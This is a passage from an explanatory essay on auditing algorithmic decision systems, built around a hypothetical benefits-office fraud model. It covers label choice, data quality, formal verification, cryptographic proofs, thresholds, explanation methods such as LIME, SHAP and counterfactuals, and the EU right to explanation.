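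A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure. People who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so the study may even understate how ill the Black patients were. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones who would gain most from the programme. But the test only needs a measure that is closer to the aim than the label is.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a system already in use, but developers can run the same test on past records before launch. Suppose the benefits office trained its model to predict whether investigators had ticked a box to report a problem. An auditor could take a random sample of old applications, ask experienced staff which ones involved a real overpayment, and group the applications by the probability the model gave them. Among applications with a probability near 0.55, investigators might have ticked the box equally often for tenants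 and homeowners. Yet real overpayments might be half as common among the tenants, because investigators had also ticked the box for late paperwork. The office should train the model on confirmed overpayments instead.

### Checking the data

Even a well-chosen label depends on the quality of the records. An auditor first checks who collected them, for what purpose, and what anyone has changed since. In the benefits office, one branch might have recorded every change of address and another only the changes that applicants reported. The model would then treat a difference in record-keeping as a difference between applicants.

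The auditor checks coverage by comparing the people in the records with the people the system will score. Counting cases by group, region and year shows where there are few records. The benefits office knows the outcome only for applications that somebody investigated. It can fill the resulting gaps by investigating a random sample of applications, but not by collecting more records in the same way.

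Individual labels can also be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to find doubtful labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A model that classified all of those photographs correctly would score no more than about 94%, and a model that had learned the labellers' habits could score higher. In the benefits office, a second investigator could decide a few hundred old cases without seeing the first decision. The rate of disagreement would give a rough measure of error, though it would miss mistakes that both investigators make.

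The auditor also looks for leakage, which occurs when training or testing uses information that the model would not have in real use. The benefits office should test its model on applications that it did not use for training. If one person applied three times and the developers put two of the applications in the training set and one in the test set, the model may do well on the third because it was trained on the other two. Leakage can also come from a field, such as a code for suspended payments that staff enter only after an investigation begins. The model would do very well in tests but lose its most useful input in real use, because new applications would not have the code yet. An auditor can search for duplicates, put all of each person's applications in the same set, and ask when staff fill in each field. The auditor can also test the model on data from a later year than the training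 data.

The answers to many of these questions should be in the datasheet, one of the documents that SMACTR auditors collect. A full datasheet records why the dataset was created, what each entry represents, how the entries were collected and labelled, what was removed, which uses are unsuitable, and who maintains the data. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards, a shorter form of documentation, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, contained the least text. A small office that builds its own dataset also lacks a large group of users asking for full documentation. Auditors still need to check completed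 sections against the data.

### What formal verification can prove

A supplier might tell the benefits office that its system has been "mathematically verified". For a learned model, this could mean that the learning procedure, the code that carries it out, or the trained model's behaviour was verified. An auditor needs to ask which, because a proof about one does not verify the others.

Mathematicians can prove that some training procedures approach the best weights. The benefits office's model is a logistic regression, and its error on the records, plotted against its weights, is shaped like a bowl. A procedure that keeps moving downhill in suitable steps will approach the bottom, where the weights fit the records best. For a large neural network, the error surface is far more complicated, and no general proof shows that training finds the best weights.

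The code needs separate evidence, and testing alone cannot prove it correct because nobody can try every input. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. People who read the code can also miss malicious parts. Programmers hold contests to write malicious code that looks innocent to other programmers, and back doors have stayed hidden for years in commercial security products that experts had reviewed.

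Despite Rice's theorem, people can prove properties of a particular program, especially one written with the proof in mind. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely and proves that it holds for every input. Researchers have verified the core of an operating system this way, and Airbus has used such methods on its avionics software.

For the benefits office, a verifier could prove that the software never counts the same form twice, or that an applicant's postcode never affects the score. But Kroll and colleagues emphasise that such a proof shows only that the code matches its specification, which may itself be unlawful or bad policy.

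Verifiers can also prove properties of a trained model, because after training it is a fixed formula. Take an applicant with no missing documents, one change of address and no previous claim, whose score is −2.2. Suppose the true numbers of missing documents and changes of address could each be up to one higher than recorded. In the worst case, correcting these errors would add 1.2 and 0.8 to the score, bringing it to −0.2. This is still below the flagging threshold of zero, so no error within that range could get the applicant flagged.

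A classifier is locally robust at a given input if every input within a set distance of it receives the same classification. This is harder to check in neural networks because numbers pass through many layers of curved functions. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CROWN, which encloses each curve between two straight lines. CROWN carries the resulting bounds through the layers to get a range that must contain the output. If the whole range lies on one side of the decision threshold, the classification cannot change. If the range crosses the threshold, the auditor cannot conclude anything, because the bounds may be too loose.

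Local robustness covers only small changes to one case, so an auditor has to choose which cases to check. It also does not show that the classification is right. If the model wrongly gives someone a score of 3 and small changes to the file do not alter that score, the wrong decision will pass the test. Proving that a model "behaves acceptably" requires a formula that defines acceptable behaviour, and that formula can be as poor a substitute as cost was for health.

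### What published code leaves out

In March 2023 X, then called Twitter, published much of the code that selects posts for the "For You" feed. The code showed how the system gathered candidate posts, ranked them and filtered the result. To rank posts, the system used a neural network to estimate the probability that the user would respond to each post in various ways. It then multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added the results. The accompanying notes listed the multipliers, including 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report.

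A reader could see from the weights, 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, that the company counted a reply as much as 27 likes. For example, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185, while a post with a 30% chance of a like and no chance of a reply would score 0.15. The company chose what to promote by setting these weights, and people can debate that choice without knowing anything else about the system.

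But the company did not publish the network's training data or its trained weights, which determine its predictions. Readers of the code therefore could not find out which posts the network expected to draw replies, or whether it favoured one political party or preferred angry posts to calm ones.

Publishing code also does not prove that a company uses it. Kroll and colleagues note that reviewing a program does not show that it produced a particular result. They add that some systems change after every decision, so a disclosed rule may be out of date before anyone analyses it.

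### How can an office prove that it applied one secret rule to everyone?

Organisations sometimes have good reasons for keeping a rule secret. If a benefits office published its formula, for example, a dishonest applicant could learn which details to hide. But applicants still need assurance that the office did not invent a special rule for them. Kroll and colleagues call this consistency "procedural regularity" and show how an office could prove it without publishing the rule.

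The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The office runs its file through a program that produces a short string, typically 128 or 256 bytes long. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the office cannot later produce a different file that matches it. The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. The benefits office could use them as follows:

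1. Before applications open, the office publishes a commitment to its scoring rule, including the threshold.
2. For each application, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and another to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. If an applicant appeals, a court can order the office to reveal the rule and the data, and can check both against the commitments.

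Every proof refers to the same commitment to the rule, so anyone can confirm that the office used one rule throughout and chose it before it knew who would apply. The method can also cover random choices. An office that investigates some applications at random could rerun the draw until a favoured applicant was not picked. To prevent this, it can derive all its random numbers from one starting value that it does not control, such as the result of a public dice roll.

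These proofs do not show that the data are correct or that the rule is fair. If the file wrongly lists two missing documents, the office can still prove that it correctly applied its rule to that number. Kroll and colleagues suggest also proving, for instance, that a credit score would have been the same if the person's gender were reversed. But a system can pass such a test and still be unfair. The health-care algorithm did not use race, so its scores would have passed the same test for race, even though Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

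### What the proofs cost

Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods could be inefficient for some applications. The extra computation should be modest for a formula as small as the benefits office's, but for larger models it depends on what the developer wants to prove.

A developer may want to prove that an answer came from the model it committed to and not from a cheaper substitute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, takes more than six minutes to prove a single run of a language model with seven billion weights. The paper's own protocol reduces the work to milliseconds by checking the values along a path through the network. However, its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and they include the weights along that path.

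Proving that a model was trained as claimed is much harder than proving that it produced a particular answer, because training involves far more computation and often uses random numbers (see the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The developer commits to the dataset and the finished model, then proves that training on that dataset produces that model. An office could use this to show that it had not added unapproved records or adjusted the model by hand.

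Another option is to prove something about the finished model, regardless of how it was trained. Zhong and colleagues do this for local robustness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does it for a language model's performance on text that an auditor chooses. The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the text. Otherwise it could tune the model to the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars for emissions tests.

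| Source | What the proof shows | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Verifiable AI*, measuring zkLLM | The committed model produced this output | Language model, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Melissaris and colleagues | Training on the committed data gives this model | 100 trees, 30,001 credit records | 22 minutes | Auditor takes part throughout |
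| Zhong and colleagues | Small changes to one input do not alter its classification | Neural network, 2.9 million weights | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The model's measured performance on the auditor's text | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

Liang and colleagues arrived at the figure of 131 seconds by timing the main operations separately, estimating some of them from measurements at other sizes, and adding the results, so it is not the measured time for one complete proof. It covers a single passage of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. At that rate, 1,000 passages processed one after another would take about 36 hours. The developer must also compute the commitment to the model once, which takes roughly half an hour for a model of that size.

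Proving the whole training of a large language model remains impractical. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a network with 10 million weights, and training takes a great many steps. Their own method avoids these long computations but provides no evidence of how the developer trained the model. The proofs for tree models require large data transfers. For the credit records, the developer and auditor exchanged 61 gigabytes. Because the auditor takes part in the exchange, the result also does not convince anyone who was not involved.

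Melissaris and colleagues point out that, because of computer arithmetic, ordinary XGBoost can give slightly different results on different machines, so there is no single correct result to check. They wrote a version with fixed-precision numbers, whose accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original. Liang and colleagues similarly work on a copy of the model with rounded weights. An auditor must then check that the organisation uses the rounded version, because the proof does not apply to the original model.

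The proof system can contain errors. Melissaris and colleagues found that a dishonest developer could exploit weaknesses in earlier systems by making numbers overflow, like a car's mileage counter returning to zero. The larger of two numbers could then appear to be the smaller, and the auditor would accept a tree that the training procedure would never have built. They added checks to prevent this.

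### Who sets the threshold?

Changing a system's configuration can change a decision even when the model and data stay the same. If the benefits office raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the minimum score for flagging an application would rise from zero to ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405. The applicant who scored 0.2 would then go through without an investigation.

Because the formula is simple, an auditor can list everyone the change would affect. Only three kinds of file have scores between 0 and 0.405: two missing documents with one move, one missing document with two moves and a previous claim, and four moves with nothing else. Some people might think it odd to investigate the last group, since their paperwork is complete. A list like this shows managers and applicants what a threshold means in practice.

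The threshold also implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. If the model's probabilities are accurate, about 55 of every 100 applications with a probability of 0.55 warrant investigation. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would miss those 55 cases but spare the other 45 applicants a needless investigation. A threshold t makes sense if a needless investigation is t / (1 − t) times as bad as a missed case. That makes the two equally bad at 0.5, and a needless investigation one and a half times as bad at 0.6 and nine times as bad at 0.9. If an investigation stops someone's rent money, 0.5 may be hard to defend. Developers often leave the threshold at 0.5 because it is the software's default, so an auditor should ask who chose it and why.

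Some organisations set the threshold by capacity instead. The hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues used percentiles, so a patient's chance of selection depended partly on how ill the other patients were. A benefits office with enough staff for 500 investigations could flag the 500 highest scores, but the same application might then pass one year and be flagged the next. Changing the threshold also cannot fix a bad label. In the hospital simulation, removing the health gap would have raised the share of Black patients at every threshold above the 50th percentile.

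Before launch, an auditor can ask for the number of needless investigations and missed cases at several thresholds, for each group of applicants. The developers should calculate these on data they did not use to choose the threshold, since otherwise the results will look better than they are. The auditor should then confirm that the installed software uses the approved value, and find out who can change it.

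### Can an auditor assume that the early stages are correct?

Mittelstadt wanted auditors to take it "for granted" that an algorithm was correctly defined and implemented, because earlier checks should already have ruled out certain unethical outcomes. This division of labour is sensible because an auditor with a few weeks cannot prove again that a standard training procedure works, and thousands of other users may already have tested the software library that runs it.

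The assumption that code is implemented correctly is weaker for software an organisation writes for itself. Few offices formally verify their software, and the program that counts missing documents has no other users to find its faults. If it counts a form twice, an auditor who assumes the code is correct might blame the model's weights and recommend retraining, which would not fix the fault. An auditor who suspects deliberate manipulation has even less reason to trust the developer.

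The health-care algorithm shows a different problem with the suggestion. Its fault was in the choice of what to predict, which comes before all three of Mittelstadt's points. The study gives no sign of faulty mathematics or code, and the algorithm predicted cost accurately, so it could have passed the checks at all three. An auditor who assumed that the definition, taken broadly to include the choice of what to predict, was correct would have missed the fault.

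A reasonable compromise is to accept what someone has already proved or widely tested and check the rest by sampling. In the benefits office, the auditor could choose 300 applications at random, count the missing documents and address changes from the original letters, and recalculate the scores with a separately written program. If all 300 scores match the office's, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the office's scores are wrong.

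## How can an auditor find out why one input got its classification?

If all 300 recalculated scores match, the auditor can trust the benefits office's software, but the applicant with two missing documents and one change of address still wants to know why the office flagged the application. The applicant could be asking how the model scores any file, which details of this file raised the score, or what would have led to a different decision. The auditor needs a different technique to answer each question, and the answers can seem contradictory even when all are correct.

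In this case, the list of relevant features that Mittelstadt was willing to accept would be "missing documents and address changes". The applicant would not learn how much each one counted or whether sending one more document would have helped. Even a list can be hard to get from outside, because reconstructing a classification scheme by leaving out one piece of data at a time can take more computing and labour than an auditor has.

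Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) treat auditing and explanation as separate routes to transparency in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*. In their account, an auditor feeds inputs to a system and studies the outputs, without needing to know its design, while an explainable system comes with a description of its reasoning. The two overlap in a functionality audit, because an explanation is a claim about the model and the auditor can test some of these claims by submitting more inputs.

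### Models that people can read

The office's formula has one weight per feature, so anyone who has it can answer all three of the applicant's possible questions by hand. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow. It might test whether two or more documents are missing and, if so, whether the applicant has moved in the past year, and flag the file if both are true. A file's path through the tree is the reason for its classification. A tree with a thousand branches can be read the same way in principle, but it is too large to follow in practice.

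An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, allows more complicated patterns. The model adds up one curve per feature, and sometimes a surface for a pair of features:

z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here b is a constant. The training procedure builds each curve from many small decision trees. In the office's linear formula every missing document adds 1.2, but in an EBM the second missing document might add 2 and the fifth might add nothing. The auditor can print each curve as a chart and read off the value it adds for a particular file.

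Reading the charts can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues used a model of this family to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One chart showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The records were correct, but asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat at home could have sent away asthmatic patients who needed that care. Because the effect of asthma was a separate term in the model, doctors could see it and remove it.

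Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Krishna, Han and colleagues write in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that people usually choose complex models because they often predict better. But Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that a carefully built readable model is often about as accurate when the data are a table of meaningful features. Both claims can be true, since neural networks have their clearest advantage with images, sound and free text. The benefits office has a table with three columns, so an auditor who found a neural network there should ask how much accuracy the office would lose by replacing it with a readable model.

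A readable model can still mislead people. If people with a previous claim also tend to have missing documents, training can shift weight from one feature to the other with almost no effect on the predictions. The size of a weight therefore does not show how much that feature matters in the world. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly readable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

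### Fitting a simple model around one case

Suppose that the office instead buys a neural network whose weights nobody can interpret. The auditor can then use a post-hoc method, which produces an explanation after the decision and leaves the model as it is. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), replaces the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. For the flagged applicant, the auditor would proceed as follows:

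1. Generate a few thousand invented files by varying the applicant's details.
2. Submit them all to the model and record the probabilities.
3. Give each invented file a weight that is larger the more it resembles the real one.
4. Fit a linear formula with few features to the weighted results, and read its coefficients.

In symbols, if f is the office's model, g the simple formula and π(x′) the weight of an invented file x′, LIME looks for the g that minimises

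Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + a penalty for complexity

The method needs only black-box access. If an auditor applied it to the office's own model in a narrow neighbourhood around this applicant, the coefficients would be roughly 0.30 for a missing document, 0.20 for an address change and 0.12 for a previous claim. Each coefficient is the slope of the probability at the applicant's position, so one more missing document would raise the probability by about 30 percentage points if the curve were straight.

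The result depends on how wide a neighbourhood the auditor chooses. Suppose a model adds a large penalty from the fourth missing document onwards. A narrow neighbourhood around an applicant with two missing documents would leave this penalty out, while a wide one would include it and make the estimated slope near the applicant less accurate. Results can also differ between runs because the invented files are generated randomly. Some of those files describe people who could not exist, and a model's output for an impossible person is poor evidence of how it treats real ones.

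"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the method helps people spot a bad model. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of them trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that the explanations can reveal a fault visible in the picture, but it does not show how often they would reveal a fault that nobody had planted.

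### Dividing a score among its features

Feature attribution methods compare the model's output for an input with a typical output, called the baseline, and divide the difference among the input's features. The most widely used version uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee adapted the rule to machine learning as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

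To find a feature's Shapley value, start with none of the applicant's details known and reveal them one at a time. Record how much the output changes when the feature in question arrives, repeat this for every possible order, and take the average. Written as a formula, with n features in all, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the model's average output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

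In a linear model the order makes no difference, and each value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's figure and the average. Suppose applicants average 0.5 missing documents and 0.5 address changes, and 30% have a previous claim. The average score is −3 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.15 = −1.85. The missing documents contribute 1.2 × (2 − 0.5) = +1.8, the address change contributes 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.4, and the absence of a previous claim contributes 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.15. Adding these to −1.85 gives the applicant's score, 0.2.

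The auditor could equally well compare the applicant with somebody else:

| Compared with | Baseline score | Missing documents | Address changes | Previous claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An empty file | −3.00 | +2.40 | +0.80 | 0 |
| The average of all applicants | −1.85 | +1.80 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| A group that averages two missing documents but is otherwise typical | −0.05 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.15 |

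Every row adds up to 0.2. The paperwork is the main reason for the flag in the second row but contributes nothing in the third. The third row compares this applicant with people whose paperwork is equally incomplete. A typical person in that group scores −0.05 and narrowly avoids a flag, so the address change made the difference for this applicant. An auditor's report should always name the comparison group, because an attribution is incomplete without it.

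The answer also depends on which output the auditor explains. Suppose the auditor starts from the first row's empty file again, but explains the flag (1 or 0) instead of the score. Adding only the missing documents gives a score of −0.6, and adding only the address change gives −2.2. Both scores are below zero, so the office flags the file only when both features are present. Whichever feature is added second therefore gets all the credit for the flag, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature half. The missing documents contribute three times as much as the address change to the score, but the same amount to the flag.

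Auditors face another choice when features are related. To treat a feature as unknown, some versions of SHAP fill it in from randomly chosen people in the comparison group. Others fill it in from people who resemble the applicant in the features already revealed. The second kind can give credit to a feature the model never uses, because that feature helps to predict one the model does use. The first kind is therefore better for checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature. Both can help an auditor who is looking for substitutes, such as a postcode standing in for ethnicity.

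The number of combinations doubles with every added feature. Three features have eight combinations and twenty have more than a million, so software for large models usually estimates the values from a sample or exploits the model's structure.

For neural networks, auditors can use integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017). The auditor picks a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x, and adds up the slope of the output with respect to each feature along the way:

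IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral with a few dozen to a few hundred small steps. The contributions again add up to the difference between the two outputs. The probability rises from 0.14 for the average applicant to 0.55 for this one. The missing documents add 0.36 and the address change adds 0.08, while having no previous claim subtracts 0.03. Computing the slopes normally requires white-box access.

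The choice of baseline can also distort attributions. In image recognition, a common baseline is an entirely black picture. A black pixel in the photograph then equals its baseline and gets an attribution of zero, even if the network recognised an animal by its black ears.

### What would have changed the decision?

Applicants may find a statement of what would have got them a different result more useful than a list of contributions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time.

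To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an input x′ that is as close as possible to the real one but gets the desired output y′. Wachter and colleagues do this by minimising

λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and λ sets the weight of that term. The distance d is the sum of the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature normally varies between people. Changing the number of missing documents by one therefore adds more to d if hardly anybody has documents missing.

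If the benefits applicant had been missing one document instead of two, the score would have been −1.0, a probability of 0.27, and the office would not have flagged the file. It also would not have flagged the file if the applicant had not moved, which gives a score of −0.6 and a probability of 0.35. (A higher threshold would also have changed the decision, but the office sets that, not the applicant.) The applicant can act on the first explanation by sending a document, but cannot undo a change of address. Somebody who thinks it unfair to treat a move as suspicious needs the second explanation, because the first does not show that moving counted.

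Unless the auditor restricts the search, it can also return a useless answer, such as a file with 1.8 missing documents or an applicant ten years younger. A counterfactual describes the model as it was when it made the decision, so the advice may no longer hold if the office retrains the model before the applicant applies again.

A major practical advantage of counterfactuals is that auditors can easily check them. The auditor submits the same file with one fewer missing document and sees whether the flag disappears. No single test file could confirm that missing documents "contributed +1.8", because that number depends on the comparison group as well as the model. A counterfactual can also point to an error in the records. If the applicant knows the missing document arrived weeks ago and is waiting in the post room, the explanation is enough to win the appeal.

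### How far can the methods be trusted?

An auditor can check an explanation of a result from the office's three-feature formula against the formula's weights. Nobody knows the correct explanation for a neural network's result in advance, so researchers have had to test explanation methods indirectly.

Adebayo and colleagues devised one such test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to its classification. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change completely. In another test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

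Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM responded to the changes. Guided backpropagation, which produces convincing pictures, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything about animals. Maps from integrated gradients also kept the object's outline, partly because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. A method that fails this test cannot be explaining what the network learned, though passing doesn't prove that a method is right. An auditor can run a version of the test in the benefits office by shuffling the outcomes in the training records, retraining the model, and checking whether the explanations change.

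Different explanation methods can also give different answers for the same case. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results differ. They objected when the top features differed, when the features were ranked differently, or when a feature raised the output according to one method and lowered it according to another. They did not mind differences in the features' scores, since 24 of them thought that scores from different methods are not comparable.

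The researchers developed six measures of disagreement from the interviews. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. When the benefits applicant is compared with the average of all applicants, the attribution ranks missing documents first and address changes second. When the applicant is compared with the group averaging two missing documents, it ranks address changes first and the previous claim second. The agreement is 0 for the top feature and 1/2 for the top two, although only the comparison group differs and the method and model are the same.

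The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed, across types of model and data. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. Both groups of participants were small, and the interviewees all worked for companies in two industries, so the percentages are rough. But a caseworker in a benefits office would probably do no better than these experienced users.

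Some disagreements disappear once the auditor works out what each method measures. LIME gives the previous claim a coefficient of about +0.12, because having one would raise the probability. SHAP gives it −0.15, because this applicant has none and that lowers the score below what is typical. Both are correct, although a practitioner in the study would have counted the opposite signs as a contradiction. Other disagreements are real errors caused by random sampling or crude approximation, which an auditor can find by repeating the calculation with more samples.

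*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it. The developer can then set the amount of disagreement as they would other properties of the model. This could spare users some confusion, but it also lets a developer produce unanimous, reassuring explanations that leave out what matters to the applicant.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that many popular explanations of complicated models are uninformative, meaning that they don't narrow down which decision functions the model could be using. A gradient, for example, gives the slope at one point, but many smooth functions share that slope and behave differently elsewhere. The result concerns worst cases, and explanations become informative when the auditor already knows that the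 model is simple enough. This is another reason to prefer readable models, or at least to seek evidence of how complicated a model is.

### When the office has something to hide

An auditor can choose the method and the comparison group, but applicants seldom can, because the office that made the decision also writes the explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this makes after-the-fact explanations unsuitable for holding organisations to account. A bank that has refused a loan has an interest in giving an explanation that the customer cannot contest, whereas a company that builds a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it wants to give them the most helpful explanation it can.

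The paper first argues that the recorded data limit what an explanation can show. If a model predicts a disease from age and blood pressure, an explanation can name age as the reason when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. The paper then argues that even within the recorded features, a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. LIME uses the slope at the applicant's position, SHAP compares the applicant with other people, and a counterfactual method uses the distance to the decision boundary. All three methods are reasonable, but they give different answers. In one of the paper's examples, four algorithms explained the same prediction for one person, from a model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first feature a large role, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.

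An organisation can therefore choose the explanation algorithm, its settings and the reference data, and can influence the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, until the explanation suits it. Suppose the benefits office suspects that its weight for address changes reflects past prejudice against people who move often. It can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants and truthfully report that missing paperwork was the main factor. It will not volunteer the comparison in which the address change decided the matter, so the applicant has nothing to challenge.

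Organisations can also deliberately design a model to mislead auditors. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built classifiers that discriminated by race when they processed real records. Both explanation methods query the model with artificial records, many of which look unlike any real person's. The classifiers detected these records and used a harmless feature to classify them, so the explanations pointed to that feature instead of race.

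Bordt and colleagues argue that testing does not solve the problems with these explanations either. An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly and would not need the explanations. They conclude that a society unwilling to give the operator of an opaque model any discretion should forbid such models in that role and require readable or otherwise constrained ones.

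I think the argument is strongest for letters to applicants and weaker for audits.

It assumes that the organisation controls the explanation, but an auditor with access to the model can run several methods, try several comparison groups and publish all the results. The auditor must still check that the model being audited is the one the office uses, which cryptographic commitments or access to the model's internals can help confirm.

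A readable model solves most of the problem. If the benefits formula were published, applicants could see that address changes carry a weight of 0.8 and redo the sum with whichever comparison group they thought relevant, though this would not settle which group is right. The drawback is that dishonest applicants could use the formula to cheat.

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, studied in theory how explanations help an auditor who cannot see the model check whether a decision depends on a particular feature. They found counterfactuals extremely helpful, even in the worst case. In the benefits model, for example, the nearest point at which the decision changes, by straight-line distance, has 0.10 fewer documents, 0.07 fewer address changes and 0.04 fewer previous claims than the applicant's file. No real file could differ by a tenth of a document, but the three changes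 are in the ratio 12 : 8 : 5, the same as the weights. If the model had secretly used the applicant's age, the nearest point would have differed in age as well. A single counterfactual of this kind, if reported truthfully, therefore reveals the relative weights of the whole linear model.

That result assumes that the explanations are honest. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers auditors or groups of users who pool many decisions and explanations and check whether they are consistent with each other. With many features, this can take an impractically large number of queries, because each explanation covers such a small region that hardly any other case falls inside it. Invented explanations could then go unnoticed.

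*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to close this gap. The organisation commits to its model and then proves that a version of LIME, run on that model, produced the explanation it sent, so it cannot make up an explanation or switch models between cases. The proof does not show that LIME was the right method or that its settings were suitable. A regulator would have to fix those choices beforehand to answer the objection by Bordt and colleagues.

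### What must an organisation tell the person?

EU law gives some people a right to an explanation, though lawyers disagreed for years about whether it did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding in the same way as the articles. Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) would have to settle the matter.

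In the case that led to the CJEU's 2025 judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to do so, saying the agency had already met its obligation, and she went to court again.

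The second Austrian court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

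The CJEU held that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used, even if the calculation is complex. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that for this kind of profiling it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

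That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The office could write to the benefits applicant that it counted two missing documents and one change of address, and that it would not have selected the application if only one document had been missing. This is much more useful than the formula to someone without mathematical training. But it lets the office choose which change to mention, which worried Bordt and colleagues. An auditor should therefore check whether the letter is true and search for other small changes that would have reversed the decision, especially ones involving sensitive features.

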